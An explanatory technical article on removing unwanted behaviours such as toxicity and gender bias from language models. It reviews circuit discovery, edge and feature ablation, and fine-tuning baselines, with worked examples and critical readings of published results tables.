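# Removing unwanted model behaviour by editing and ablating circuits

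## What is a circuit, and when has a behaviour been removed from a model?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Training on large amounts of internet text gives a model useful abilities, but also behaviours its developers do not want, such as abusive language, stereotyped guesses about gender or the recall of private data. Developers usually try to correct these behaviours by fine-tuning the model, which means adjusting its weights (the numbers learned in training) through further training on a smaller set of examples. Another approach comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out which computations inside a network produce which outputs. If a small part of the network, called a circuit, produces the unwanted behaviour, an engineer could disable or retrain that part and leave the rest alone.

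Whether this beats fine-tuning is an empirical matter, but the answer depends heavily on what counts as a circuit and what counts as removal.

### The transformer as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. These layers contain attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another, and MLPs, which are small feed-forward networks that transform the vector at each position separately.

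*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how these components communicate. Each one reads its input from a running total, called the residual stream, and adds its output to that total. At any point, the stream is just the sum of the token's original vector and everything earlier components have added.

The stream is a sum, so the input to component *i* is y₀ + y₁ + … + yᵢ₋₁, where y₀ is the token's vector and every other term is the output of one earlier component. An experimenter can change one of these terms for component *i* without changing it for any other component. Researchers therefore draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one that receives its output.

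GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that many circuit studies use, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, counted 158 nodes in it (144 heads, 12 MLP layers, the input and the output) and 11,611 edges. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, gave a higher figure of 32,491 edges for the same model because they counted edges to each head's query, key and value inputs separately. The same number of edges may therefore cover different amounts of the model in different papers.

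A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit operationally as a sparse set of components and connections that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification, and the circuit for it contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. The standard test of a circuit is faithfulness. If an experimenter replaces every signal outside the circuit with an uninformative one, the model should still do the task about as well as before.

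### Finding the circuit

Most discovery methods build on activation patching. An activation is the value a component outputs on a particular prompt, and patching means overwriting that value with one from a different prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with two sentences about landmarks:

1. Run the model on a corrupted prompt, "The Louvre is in", and save every component's output. The expected next word is "Paris".
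2. Run it on the clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record how much higher "Rome" scores than "Paris".
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite the output of one component with the value saved in step 1. Everything downstream then runs as normal.
4. Check how far the gap between "Rome" and "Paris" has moved.

If the gap shrinks, the component carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. A component that only detects that the text is in English has nearly the same output on both prompts, so patching it changes little. To test an edge instead of a whole component, the experimenter passes the saved value to a single later component, while the others still receive the original value.

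Patching can also copy clean values into the corrupted run, and the two directions can give different results. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce "Rome". Restoring one of them in the corrupted run brings the answer back, so each looks important. Corrupting one of them in the clean run doesn't change the answer, because the other still produces it. Removing the behaviour requires disabling both heads, so a search that disables one head at a time will miss them.

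Patching by hand is slow, and three families of automated method have taken over the search.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, a greedy pruning method. ACDC works backwards from the output, patching one edge at a time and permanently deleting the edge if the model's predictions shift by less than a chosen threshold. On a task where GPT-2 Small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges.

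Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge, which avoids a separate run for every edge. It multiplies the difference between an edge's corrupted and clean signals by the gradient, the rate at which the task loss changes as the receiving component's input changes. The estimate is rough. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reported only a weak correlation with true patching effects (R² = 0.27). EAP fails badly where the loss is flat at the clean input, because the score is then near zero even if a full patch would change the loss a lot. Hanna and colleagues' variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs (five in their experiments), which finds many of the edges that EAP misses.

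**Learned masks.** In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues attached an adjustable number to every edge, where 1 passes the clean signal and 0 passes the corrupted one. They trained the numbers together, with an objective that favoured keeping fewer edges, then rounded each to 0 or 1. Unlike EAP, this method accounts for interactions between edges, and it scaled to CodeLlama-13B, a model with 3.88 million edges.

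None of these methods guarantees a unique circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC repeatedly on one copying task in five small models, varying only how common the words in the prompts were, and obtained 75 circuits. The circuits had different edges but were largely interchangeable in function. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of the word-frequency conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Cutting the edges that one search returned may therefore leave another working route in place.

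### Four kinds of ablation

To ablate a component or an edge is to replace its signal with an uninformative value. There are several candidates for that value:

- Zero ablation uses zero.
- Mean ablation uses the signal's average over a dataset.
- Resample ablation uses the signal from another input, either a random one or a matched corrupted prompt as in the Louvre example.
- Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed, uses whichever constant keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones.

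A made-up example shows how much these can differ. On five equally common prompts, a head adds 10, 10, 10, 12 and 18 to the score of some word. The damage from ablation is the average distance between the head's original number and its replacement.

| Ablation | Replacement value | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 | 12.00 |
| Resample | one of the five numbers, drawn at random | 2.88 |
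| Mean | 12 | 2.40 |
| Optimal | 10 | 2.00 |

A researcher who counts a head as important when the error exceeds 2.5 would keep this one under zero or resample ablation and discard it under the other two. Most of the damage from zero ablation comes from removing a contribution of 10 or more that the head makes on every prompt, rather than from removing information about the particular prompt.

Real models show the same pattern. On the indirect object task, Li and Janson found that for the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7% of that from resampling and 33.0% of that from mean ablation. They attribute the extra loss from the other three methods to "spoofing", in which the replacement value not only deletes information but also gives later components a misleading or incoherent signal.

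The choice of ablation method can even change which edges belong to the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One of its edges carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Resampling leaves that information intact, so the edge looks dispensable, but zero ablation destroys it and makes the edge look essential. They also rescored Wang and colleagues' circuit, which had a published faithfulness of 87%, and got scores above 100% or below 0% with other reasonable-looking ablation choices.

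This matters more for removal than for explanation. Experiments use the replacement value only to take a measurement, but when a model runs permanently with the ablation in place, any spoofing becomes a side effect for its users.

### Three tests of removal

Li and colleagues gave a formal definition of behaviour removal. They treat a behaviour as a distribution D of inputs and outputs on which the model M has low loss, L(M, D) < K for some chosen K. (Low loss means that the model predicts those outputs well.) The edited model M* should satisfy two conditions:

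- **Efficacy:** L(M*, D) > K, so the model no longer predicts the unwanted outputs well.
- **Specificity:** L(M*, D′) ≤ L(M, D′) for every behaviour D′ that has no overlap with D, so nothing else gets worse.

Nobody can check every other behaviour, so in practice testers measure specificity on a sample, and the result depends on which behaviours they include. *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark for removing knowledge, starts from a model fine-tuned on questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The model should forget 2, 10 or 20 of these authors (the forget set) and remember the rest (the retain set). The benchmark also includes questions about real authors and, further from the target, general world facts, so that testers can see how far the damage spreads.

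Efficacy tests can also mislead, because a model has high loss on the unwanted text if it outputs gibberish or has merely stopped using the exact wording. *TOFU* addresses the wording problem by comparing the probability of a paraphrased correct answer with the probabilities of several wrong answers in the same format. If the correct answer is more probable, the model still contains the information.

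The third test is durability, which means that the behaviour stays gone under new prompts, after further training, or after compression such as quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision). One common way to check this is the relearning test, in which researchers retrain the edited model on part of the removed material and see whether the rest returns. *Simplicity Prevails* (2024), for example, retrained on 20% of one of the *TOFU* forget sets for three passes. If material outside the retraining set returns quickly, this suggests that the edit suppressed it rather than erased it.

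### The fine-tuning baselines

Circuit-based removal has to be compared with something, and the comparison is usually full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights towards the same goal. Five versions recur:

- **Gradient ascent** runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set, raising the loss there. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed that it tends to wreck the whole model, because the push does not weaken once the material is gone.
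- **Joint training** minimises the retain loss minus a multiple of the forget loss, so that one term pulls against the other.
- **Negative preference optimisation (NPO)**, which Zhang and colleagues proposed as the fix, lowers the probability of forget-set answers relative to the original model, with a push that fades as that probability falls.
- **Preference optimisation (PO)** trains the model to answer forget-set questions with "I do not know" or similar. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) objects that a new response template does not eliminate the knowledge underneath.
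- **Task arithmetic** fine-tunes a copy of the model towards the unwanted behaviour, takes the difference in weights and subtracts it from the original.

The evidence on task arithmetic is mixed. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), subtracting a toxic direction from the weights of GPT-2 Large cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little loss in general text prediction. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) found that plain subtraction worked poorly on the larger Llama-2-7B, because the toxic direction shares components with other tasks.

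### Three ways to act on a circuit

Papers on circuit-based removal often sound as if they all do the same thing, but they intervene at different points.

Some methods ablate the circuit while the model runs. Extra software replaces the chosen signals on every prompt, leaving the stored weights unchanged. Li and colleagues' targeted edge ablation works this way, partly because an edge between two distant components may not correspond to any particular weight to delete. Anyone who has the weights can easily reverse the edit by running the model without the extra software.

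Other methods edit the weights permanently, for example by setting a head's output weights to zero or by applying task arithmetic only to weights inside the circuit. The change is then part of the saved model, which needs no special software to run.

A third group trains the model with an ordinary unlearning loss but updates only the weights inside the circuit. The circuit is used only for localisation, which means choosing which parts an edit may change, and the training removes the behaviour. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) provides software for this restricted training and compares it with full fine-tuning and with a random control, in which the same training recipe updates an equally large but randomly chosen set of weights. The random control helps show whether a good result comes from changing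 the right weights or just from changing few of them.

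## How does cutting a few connections make GPT-2 less toxic?

Li and colleagues used targeted edge ablation to look for a few connections (edges) in GPT-2 Small that carry toxic language and switch them off while the model ran. Cutting 12 edges lowered the average toxicity of the model's replies to the worst prompts from 0.944 to 0.567, on a scale from 0 to 1, with almost no effect on ordinary text. Fine-tuning lowered the same score to 0.008, but it badly damaged the model's handling of ordinary text that follows something toxic.

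(The "circuit breakers" of *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) are something else: that method trains a model to disrupt its internal representations of harmful content, and it cuts no edges.)

### Where the 11,611 edges come from

Every component has one incoming edge from the input and one from each component before it. Number the layers of GPT-2 Small from 1 to 12. A head in layer *i* receives the input, plus 12 heads and one MLP from each of the *i* − 1 layers before it, which makes 1 + 13(*i* − 1) edges. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and have no edges between them. The MLP in layer *i* runs after that layer's heads, so it has 12 more incoming edges than they do. Summing 1 + 13(*i* − 1) over the 12 layers gives 870, and the rest is arithmetic:

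- Edges into heads: 12 × 870 = 10,440
- Edges into MLPs: 870 + 12 × 12 = 1,014
- Edges into the output: 1 + 144 + 12 = 157

The total is 11,611.

### Learning which edges to cut

The search starts from the intact model and keeps its weights frozen. Each edge *e* gets an adjustable number wₑ between 0 and 1, and the receiving component sees a blend:

wₑ · v + (1 − wₑ) · μ

Here v is the sender's real output and μ is the replacement value. Li and colleagues trained one mask with zero as the replacement and another with the sender's mean output. Every wₑ starts at 1, so at first nothing changes. Gradient descent then adjusts all the numbers together to minimise

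L(W, ordinary text) − α · L(W, toxic text) + λ(t) · R(W)

The first two terms are the joint-training objective from the fine-tuning baselines, with α = 0.2 for the zero-ablation mask and 0.15 for the mean-ablation mask. The third term is meant to keep the number of cuts small. Its weight, λ(t) = (t − 20)/10,000, rises during training because Li and colleagues found that with a rising penalty, the search first removes the behaviour and then drops unnecessary cuts. After training, every wₑ at or below a threshold becomes 0 (a cut) and the rest become 1.

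The printed formula for the GPT-2 penalty, R, contradicts the paper's own description, in which R penalises large sets of cut edges. The formula is the sum of all the wₑ, which is at its maximum, 11,611, when no edge is cut and falls by one with each cut. Once λ is positive, the formula therefore rewards cutting, and the reward grows throughout training. It also contradicts the appendix, where a similar experiment on a digit classifier uses the sum of √(1 − wₑ), which is zero for an intact model and grows with every cut.

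The GPT-2 penalty must therefore count cuts, most simply as the sum of (1 − wₑ). This would explain the odd-looking schedule for λ. At t = 0, λ is −0.002, so the penalty term slightly rewards cuts. At t = 20, λ is zero and the term has no effect. By t = 1,020, a cut has to improve the first two terms by at least 0.1 to be worth keeping.

A penalty that adds up (1 − wₑ) is the same for two half-cut edges as for one fully cut edge. Taking the square root of each term makes the penalty 1.41 for the two half-cuts and 1 for the full cut, so the search favours cutting one edge fully. This matters because rounding a half-cut edge changes the model after training has finished. Li and Janson later warned that values optimised directly, as here, can get stuck between 0 and 1. Their own search method samples the values at random during training to avoid this.

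### Why look for a cut rather than a circuit?

Discovery methods look for edges that are enough to produce a behaviour. Removing the behaviour is a different problem, as a toy graph shows.

Suppose a model has two components, A and B, that both detect hostile posts, and a signal from either one is enough to make the output a swear word. A also feeds a component D, which closes quotation marks. The graph has six edges: input→A, input→B, A→output, B→output, A→D and D→output. The path input→A→output is a circuit for swearing, since the model still swears when every other edge is ablated. Here is what happens under three possible edits:

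| Edges cut | Swearing | Closing quotation marks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| input→A and A→output (the circuit) | continues through B | lost |
| input→A and input→B | stops | lost |
| A→output and B→output | stops | kept |

Cutting the whole circuit doesn't stop the swearing, because B still reaches the output. The edit must break every route, and the best place to break A's route is after the branch to D. The training objective favours the last row, which has high loss on swearing and low loss on everything else. Ablating A and B as whole components would also stop the swearing, but D would lose its input, which cutting individual edges avoids.

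Li and colleagues describe a circuit as a vertical path through the graph and their own edit as a horizontal cut across it. They write that the edges of a circuit are sufficient for the behaviour, while those of a cut are necessary. The edges of a cut are necessary as a set. In the toy graph, the model can still swear if either A→output or B→output is removed, but not if both are.

Larger models have this kind of redundancy too. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) examined circuits for the indirect object task in eight models and measured what share of their edges mattered individually. The median was 0% in the unmodified models and only 15% after extra training designed to concentrate the behaviour in fewer edges. Yet cutting all the edges of a concentrated circuit at once lowered median accuracy to 0.52, compared with 0.98 after cutting the same number of random edges. A search that tests edges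 one at a time would have missed most of the circuit's edges, which is a good reason to train the whole mask together.

Finding connections to cut doesn't explain the behaviour, though. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) pruned individual weights that support harmful output and found them necessary but not sufficient. A model that keeps only those weights, with all others set to zero, collapses. Harmful text also depends on the model's general ability to write. Similarly, the 12 edges in GPT-2 show where toxic output can be interrupted, but Li and colleagues don't explain what each one does.

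A small cut may also be less sensitive to the choice of replacement value. Testing a circuit means ablating nearly everything else in the model, and the result can depend heavily on the values used as replacements. In *Circuit Condensation*, a 64-edge circuit for completing code documentation in Gemma-3-1B scored 0.00 under mean ablation instead of the usual patching. The paper's results are consistent with this sensitivity growing as more edges are ablated. If it does, a 12-edge cut should be affected relatively little.

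### The toxicity results

Li and colleagues took their toxic examples from 4chan's Politically Incorrect board, sampling posts that Google's Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, had rated above 0.9. For ordinary text, they used 10,000 samples from OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages that stands in for GPT-2's training data.

They measured efficacy by the model's loss on held-out toxic text, which should rise, and the toxicity of its continuations of toxic prompts, which should fall. A classifier called Detoxify scored the toxicity. They also computed each measure on only the cases where the original model behaved worst: toxic sequences it predicted well (loss below 5) and prompts to which it gave a highly toxic reply (score above 0.9). For specificity, they measured loss on ordinary text, both alone and after a toxic passage.

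| Measure | Original | Gradient ascent | Task arithmetic | Joint fine-tuning | 12 edges cut (zero ablation) | 84 edges cut (mean ablation) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss on toxic text | 4.954 | 21.339 | 5.357 | 11.817 | 5.027 | 4.895 |
| Loss on toxic text, filtered | 4.435 | 20.980 | 4.827 | 13.020 | 4.486 | 4.470 |
| Toxicity of replies | 0.453 | 0.015 | 0.351 | 0.009 | 0.328 | 0.280 |
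| Toxicity of replies, worst prompts | 0.944 | 0.013 | 0.631 | 0.008 | 0.567 | 0.441 |
| Loss on ordinary text | 4.264 | 15.287 | 4.427 | 4.240 | 4.280 | 4.180 |
| Loss on ordinary text after a toxic passage | 4.617 | 18.415 | 4.731 | 7.402 | 4.623 | 4.515 |

The mask that cut 12 edges lowered the average toxicity score of the model's replies by 28% across all toxic prompts, and the mask that cut 84 lowered it by 38%. On the worst prompts, the reductions were 40% and 53%.

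The figures for the worst prompts probably overstate how well every method in the table works. Li and colleagues picked those prompts because the original model happened to answer each of them with something very toxic. Almost any change to the model would produce different replies, and some would be milder just by chance. The average over all prompts doesn't have this selection problem, so it is more reliable. Cutting 12 random edges would have shown how large this selection effect is, but the paper has no such control.

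Fine-tuning did far better on toxicity, but a low toxicity score means little by itself. The model trained with gradient ascent scores 0.013, but its loss on ordinary text is 15.287, so it is no longer usable as a language model. Joint fine-tuning is a more serious competitor because its loss on ordinary text alone is slightly lower than the original model's. But when ordinary text follows a toxic passage, the loss rises from 4.617 to 7.402. Assuming the usual natural logs, this means the probability the model gives the correct next token typically falls by a factor of about 16. Some of the near-zero toxicity score may therefore come from broken text, which a toxicity classifier has little reason to flag.

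With edges cut, the loss after a toxic passage stays at 4.623 or 4.515. This is the paper's best result for edge ablation, and it matters in practice because a deployed model should still answer sensibly when a user is abusive. The baseline could have been stronger, though, because its joint objective contains no examples of ordinary text after a toxic passage. Adding some might repair much of the damage.

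In Li and colleagues' table, the 12-edge cut beats task arithmetic on four of the six measures of efficacy and specificity, although they write that it does so on all of them. Task arithmetic raised the loss on toxic text more, both overall (5.357 against 5.027) and on the filtered sequences (4.827 against 4.486).

The masks in the last two columns differ in replacement value and α as well as in the number of cuts. The replacement value or α could account for part of the gap, so we can't conclude from these columns that more cuts work better.

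### Did the edit remove the behaviour?

By Li and colleagues' own definition, cutting edges mostly fails to remove GPT-2's toxic behaviour. The definition requires the loss on toxic text to be above some threshold K. They never state K for toxicity, but they use a loss of 5 as the cutoff for text that the original model predicts well. On those sequences, the average loss rose from 4.435 to 4.486 with 12 edges cut and to 4.470 with 84, so it stayed below 5.

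Across all toxic text, the 12-edge cut raised the loss by 0.073, which makes the typical next token about 7% less probable. The 84-edge cut lowered the loss by 0.059, so the resulting model predicts toxic posts slightly better than the original. Joint fine-tuning made the typical token in a toxic post nearly a thousand times less probable.

Leaving out the penalty, the objective that produced the masks is the loss on ordinary text minus α times the loss on toxic text, and lower is better. On held-out text, the 12-edge cut changes it by 0.016 − 0.2 × 0.073, or about +0.001, which is essentially no gain. The 84-edge cut improves it by 0.075, but only because the model got better at ordinary text; its loss on toxic text fell, when the aim was to raise it.

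The replies became clearly less toxic, yet the loss on toxic text hardly moved. The most likely explanation is that the loss averages over every token in a post, and most tokens in even a vile post are ordinary words. Suppose one token in 50 is a slur and an edit makes slurs ten times less likely while leaving everything else alone. The model would produce far fewer slurs, but the average loss would rise by only ln(10)/50, or about 0.046. The measured change of 0.073 is compatible with an edit of this kind. If that is what happened, the formal definition is a poor test of whether toxicity has been removed, and the reply scores are more informative.

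Even on the reply scores, cutting the connections reduces toxicity but doesn't eliminate it. The edited model averages 0.441 on the worst prompts, close to the original model's score on toxic prompts in general.

### Two claimed advantages over fine-tuning

Li and colleagues give two reasons to expect edge ablation to beat fine-tuning.

The first is limited expressivity. Web text contains some toxic material, so the joint objective is slightly contradictory, rewarding low loss on toxic passages in the ordinary text and high loss on the listed toxic examples. A model with enough freedom can satisfy both by memorising the listed examples, but it would then remain toxic everywhere else. A mask can't memorise them because it holds too little information. There are about 2¹³³ ways to choose 12 edges out of 11,611, so the edit contains around 133 bits, as much as a 17-character string, whereas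 fine-tuning GPT-2 Small adjusts roughly 124 million weights.

The argument is sound, but the predicted failure didn't occur. Joint fine-tuning generalised very well to toxic text it had not seen, with a loss of 11.817 and an average reply score of 0.009. Li and colleagues stopped the training early to prevent overfitting, so the risk may be real without that precaution. Fine-tuning did, however, spread too far and disrupt ordinary text near toxic text. The masks may well have avoided this because of their limited expressivity, but that may also be why they removed so much less toxicity. The paper doesn't include a fine-tuning run restricted to a small number of weights, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

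The second claimed advantage of ablation is that it preserves the model's internal structure. Li and colleagues argue that even light fine-tuning could reorganise a model's computation and so invalidate earlier interpretability work on it, whereas ablation only removes information. They didn't test this, which they could have done by checking whether a known circuit, such as the one for identifying indirect objects, still works the same way after fine-tuning and after ablation.

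Later evidence gives some support to the claim about fine-tuning. In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) used edge attribution patching to rank the edges behind nationality bias in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-2. They then fine-tuned the models on Shakespeare, which has nothing to do with nationality. The bias stayed the same, but the top-ranked edges changed noticeably. The fine-tuning may have rerouted the computation, but the rankings may also be unstable. The second possibility is worth taking seriously because Bayat Makou and colleagues found interchangeable circuits that had different edges but did the same job.

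The claim about ablation is weaker than it sounds, because a cut can do more than reduce the information about the prompt that reaches later components. The 12-edge mask uses zero ablation, the kind most prone to the spoofing that Li and Janson described. Other components may also offset a cut, which would change how the model computes its answer even though no weight has changed.

### A cleaner success on handwritten digits

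The appendix to Li and colleagues' paper applies the method to a much simpler network, a handwritten-digit classifier with a single hidden layer of 50 neurons. The aim was to make the classifier unable to recognise one digit, such as 3, using only 30 examples of that digit.

A trivial solution is to disconnect the output neuron for 3. To rule this out, they merged the ten digits into five pairs, each with a shared output neuron, so the network still needed the neuron for 3 to recognise the digit paired with 3.

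The search cut 400 of about 38,000 edges. Accuracy on held-out 3s fell from nearly perfect to 21% (guessing would give 20%), while accuracy on the other digits fell from 99% to 97%. This is much closer to removing the behaviour than the GPT-2 result. But the problem is also easier, because the network is tiny, the behaviour is precisely defined, and each edge corresponds to a single weight, which gave the search much finer control over what it removed. In GPT-2, an edge between two components carries a whole vector, which may mix toxic and harmless information.

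Li and colleagues acknowledge this coarseness and suggest splitting attention heads into their query, key and value inputs to make the cuts more precise. They also note that resampled values might be better replacements than zeros or means, and that stronger baselines and other ways of learning the mask would make the results more convincing. The experiment also lacks a random control, and all the toxicity results come from one small model. Its only test of durability is on held-out prompts.

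### Later work on toxicity and bias

The closest successor is the bias study by Chandna and colleagues, which also intervenes on edges while the model runs. They feed the chosen edges signals from a matched prompt instead of zeros or means. For "Afghan people are so", the matched prompt is "Emirati people are so", because they had found no bias in the models' completions about Emiratis. Intervening on the top 400 edges of GPT-2 Small reduced its measured bias by 20% to 36%, depending on the type of bias and the sentence template.

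The side effects were larger than any in the toxicity experiment. The nationality edits lowered GPT-2 Small's score for judging whether sentences are grammatical by 18% to 23% and its score for recognising names by 13% to 20%. The gender edits lowered both scores by less than 3%. Results were less consistent in the bigger models. In GPT-2 Large, intervening on 1,000 edges cut nationality bias by 71% on one sentence template and raised it by 9% on the other.

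One probable reason for the extra damage is that Chandna and colleagues ranked edges only by their estimated effect on bias, whereas the objective for the toxicity mask also included ordinary text to protect other abilities. But Li and colleagues measured specificity only as average loss on text, which could easily hide a drop in a particular skill like grammar judgement.

Other studies have included the missing control. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the 20 top-ranked edges for a task that depends on whether something is alive, then tried many other sets of 20 taken from the next-ranked edges. In Qwen 3 4B, ablating the top 20 reduced faithfulness to 0.015, while the most damaging alternative set left it at 0.583. This is a demanding comparison because the alternatives also ranked highly. It shows that a very small set of edges can matter much more to a task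 than other edges do, although the task tests an ordinary language ability rather than an unwanted behaviour.

Recent controlled experiments on toxicity change components rather than edges. *Head Pursuit* (2025) flipped the sign of the outputs of 8, 16 or 32 selected attention heads in the language model Mistral. The model gave noticeably fewer toxic replies on two sets of prompts, while flipping random heads left toxicity about the same or increased it. *CausalDetox* (2026) selects heads by the estimated probability that they are both necessary and sufficient for toxic output. It either steers those heads while the model runs or uses them to guide fine-tuning, which makes the change permanent.

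However, restricting the search to attention heads may be a mistake. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) decoded the signals at six kinds of location in each layer into words, to see where toxic words show up. They then subtracted a toxicity direction at each kind of location and measured the effect on the model's output. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the locations that showed more toxicity tended to be those where editing reduced it less (the two rankings had a correlation of −0.43). MLP outputs showed the least toxicity, but editing them reduced the model's toxicity the most. MLP inputs showed a lot, and editing them made the model more toxic. Li and colleagues' mask avoids this problem in principle, because it covers MLPs as well as heads and selects edges by how cutting them changes the loss.

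## How can a classifier's reliance on gender be cut out?

Cutting an edge removes everything in the vector it carries, wanted or not. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) instead split each vector into "features", many of which respond to one recognisable concept, such as female names, and switched off the ones they judged irrelevant to the task. They tested this on a classifier that was meant to distinguish professors from nurses but relied mostly on gender. After they cut 55 features and retrained the final layer, its accuracy on balanced test data rose from 61.9% to 93.1%, about the same as that of a classifier trained on balanced data.

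### Splitting a vector into features

Neurons, the single entries in a vector, are the obvious finer target, but they rarely represent just one concept each. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model encodes more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is a direction spread over many neurons.

A made-up example with two neurons shows why this matters for removal. Suppose "female" points along (0.8, 0.6) and "nursing" along (0.6, −0.8). A biography with 5 units of each gives the vector (7, −1).

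| Edit | Resulting vector | "Female" left | "Nursing" left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (7, −1) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Set neuron 1 to zero | (0, −1) | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| Set neuron 2 to zero | (7, 0) | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Subtract 5 units of "female" | (3, −4) | 0.0 | 5.0 |

Zeroing the first neuron removes both concepts, and zeroing the second removes neither. Subtracting along the right direction removes one concept without affecting the other.

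A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that searches for such directions. It rewrites a vector x as

x = f₁(x)·v₁ + f₂(x)·v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly the feature is active on this input. The term b is the same for every input, and ε(x) is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the fᵢ(x), which keeps most of them at zero. People work out what a feature stands for only after training, by reading the text on which it is active.

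Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders with 32,768 features each on Pythia-70M, a small language model whose vectors have 512 entries. In the residual stream, only about 50 to 110 of these features are active on a typical token. To ablate feature i, they subtract fᵢ(x)·vᵢ from the vector x and leave everything else unchanged, including the error ε(x).

Features are much easier to read than neurons. In an earlier version of the paper, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) had people rate interpretability from 0 to 100. The neurons that mattered most to the biography classifier averaged 36.0, and the features that mattered most averaged 81.5. (The raters were machine-learning researchers with an interest in AI alignment, so they were hardly a random sample.)

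Removing a behaviour also takes fewer ablations with features than with neurons. Marks and colleagues could destroy Pythia-70M's performance on a subject-verb agreement task by ablating a few nodes of a feature circuit, but needed to ablate hundreds of neurons for the same effect.

### SHIFT, step by step

The biographies come from Bias in Bios, a 2019 dataset that labels each one with a profession and a gender. Marks and colleagues made two sets from it. The ambiguous set, for training, contains only male professors and female nurses, so the labels don't indicate whether the classifier should learn profession or gender. The balanced set, for testing, has equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

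They call their method SHIFT, for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming. With the training of the classifier included, it goes like this:

1. **Train the classifier.** Freeze the language model, average its activations over all the tokens in a biography, and fit a linear classifier to these averages using the ambiguous set.
2. **Find the feature circuit.** For each feature, estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if the feature were zero. Keep the features whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold.
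3. **Judge each feature.** A person looks at the passages that activate it most and the words it makes more likely, then decides whether it is relevant to the profession.
4. **Ablate** the irrelevant features by setting them to zero.
5. **Retrain the final layer (optional).** Fit the linear classifier again on the same ambiguous set, now using activations from the ablated model.

The estimate in step 2 applies the idea of EAP-IG to features, using zero as the replacement value and averaging the gradient over ten points. Marks and colleagues sum the estimates over the tokens in each biography, then average these sums over biographies.

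This gave 67 features for Pythia-70M and 46 for Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from Google. Many detect only gendered pronouns or names. One is active on female-related words in biographies of women and promotes "husband" and "née", so the researchers cut it. Another responds to "RN" and "nurse", so they kept it. In all, they cut 55 of the 67 in Pythia and 43 of the 46 in Gemma.

The discovery method also scores the edges between features, but SHIFT does not use them. It treats the circuit as a list of influential features.

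### Results on the balanced set

Marks and colleagues report three percentages. Profession accuracy is how often the classifier's output matches the person's profession, and it should be high. Gender accuracy is how often the output matches the person's gender (professor for men, nurse for women), and it should be close to 50%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest profession accuracy among the four combinations of profession and gender.

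They compared SHIFT with several alternatives:

- **Concept-bottleneck probing** describes each biography only by its similarity to 20 hand-picked words, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and trains a classifier on those 20 numbers.
- **Random features** ablates the same number of features, chosen at random.
- **The feature skyline** uses the balanced labels to find the 55 (or 43) features in the circuit that contribute most to gender accuracy, and ablates those.
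- **The neuron skyline** does the same with neurons, using mean ablation.
- **The oracle** is a classifier trained on the balanced set.

| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Concept-bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
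| Random features | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
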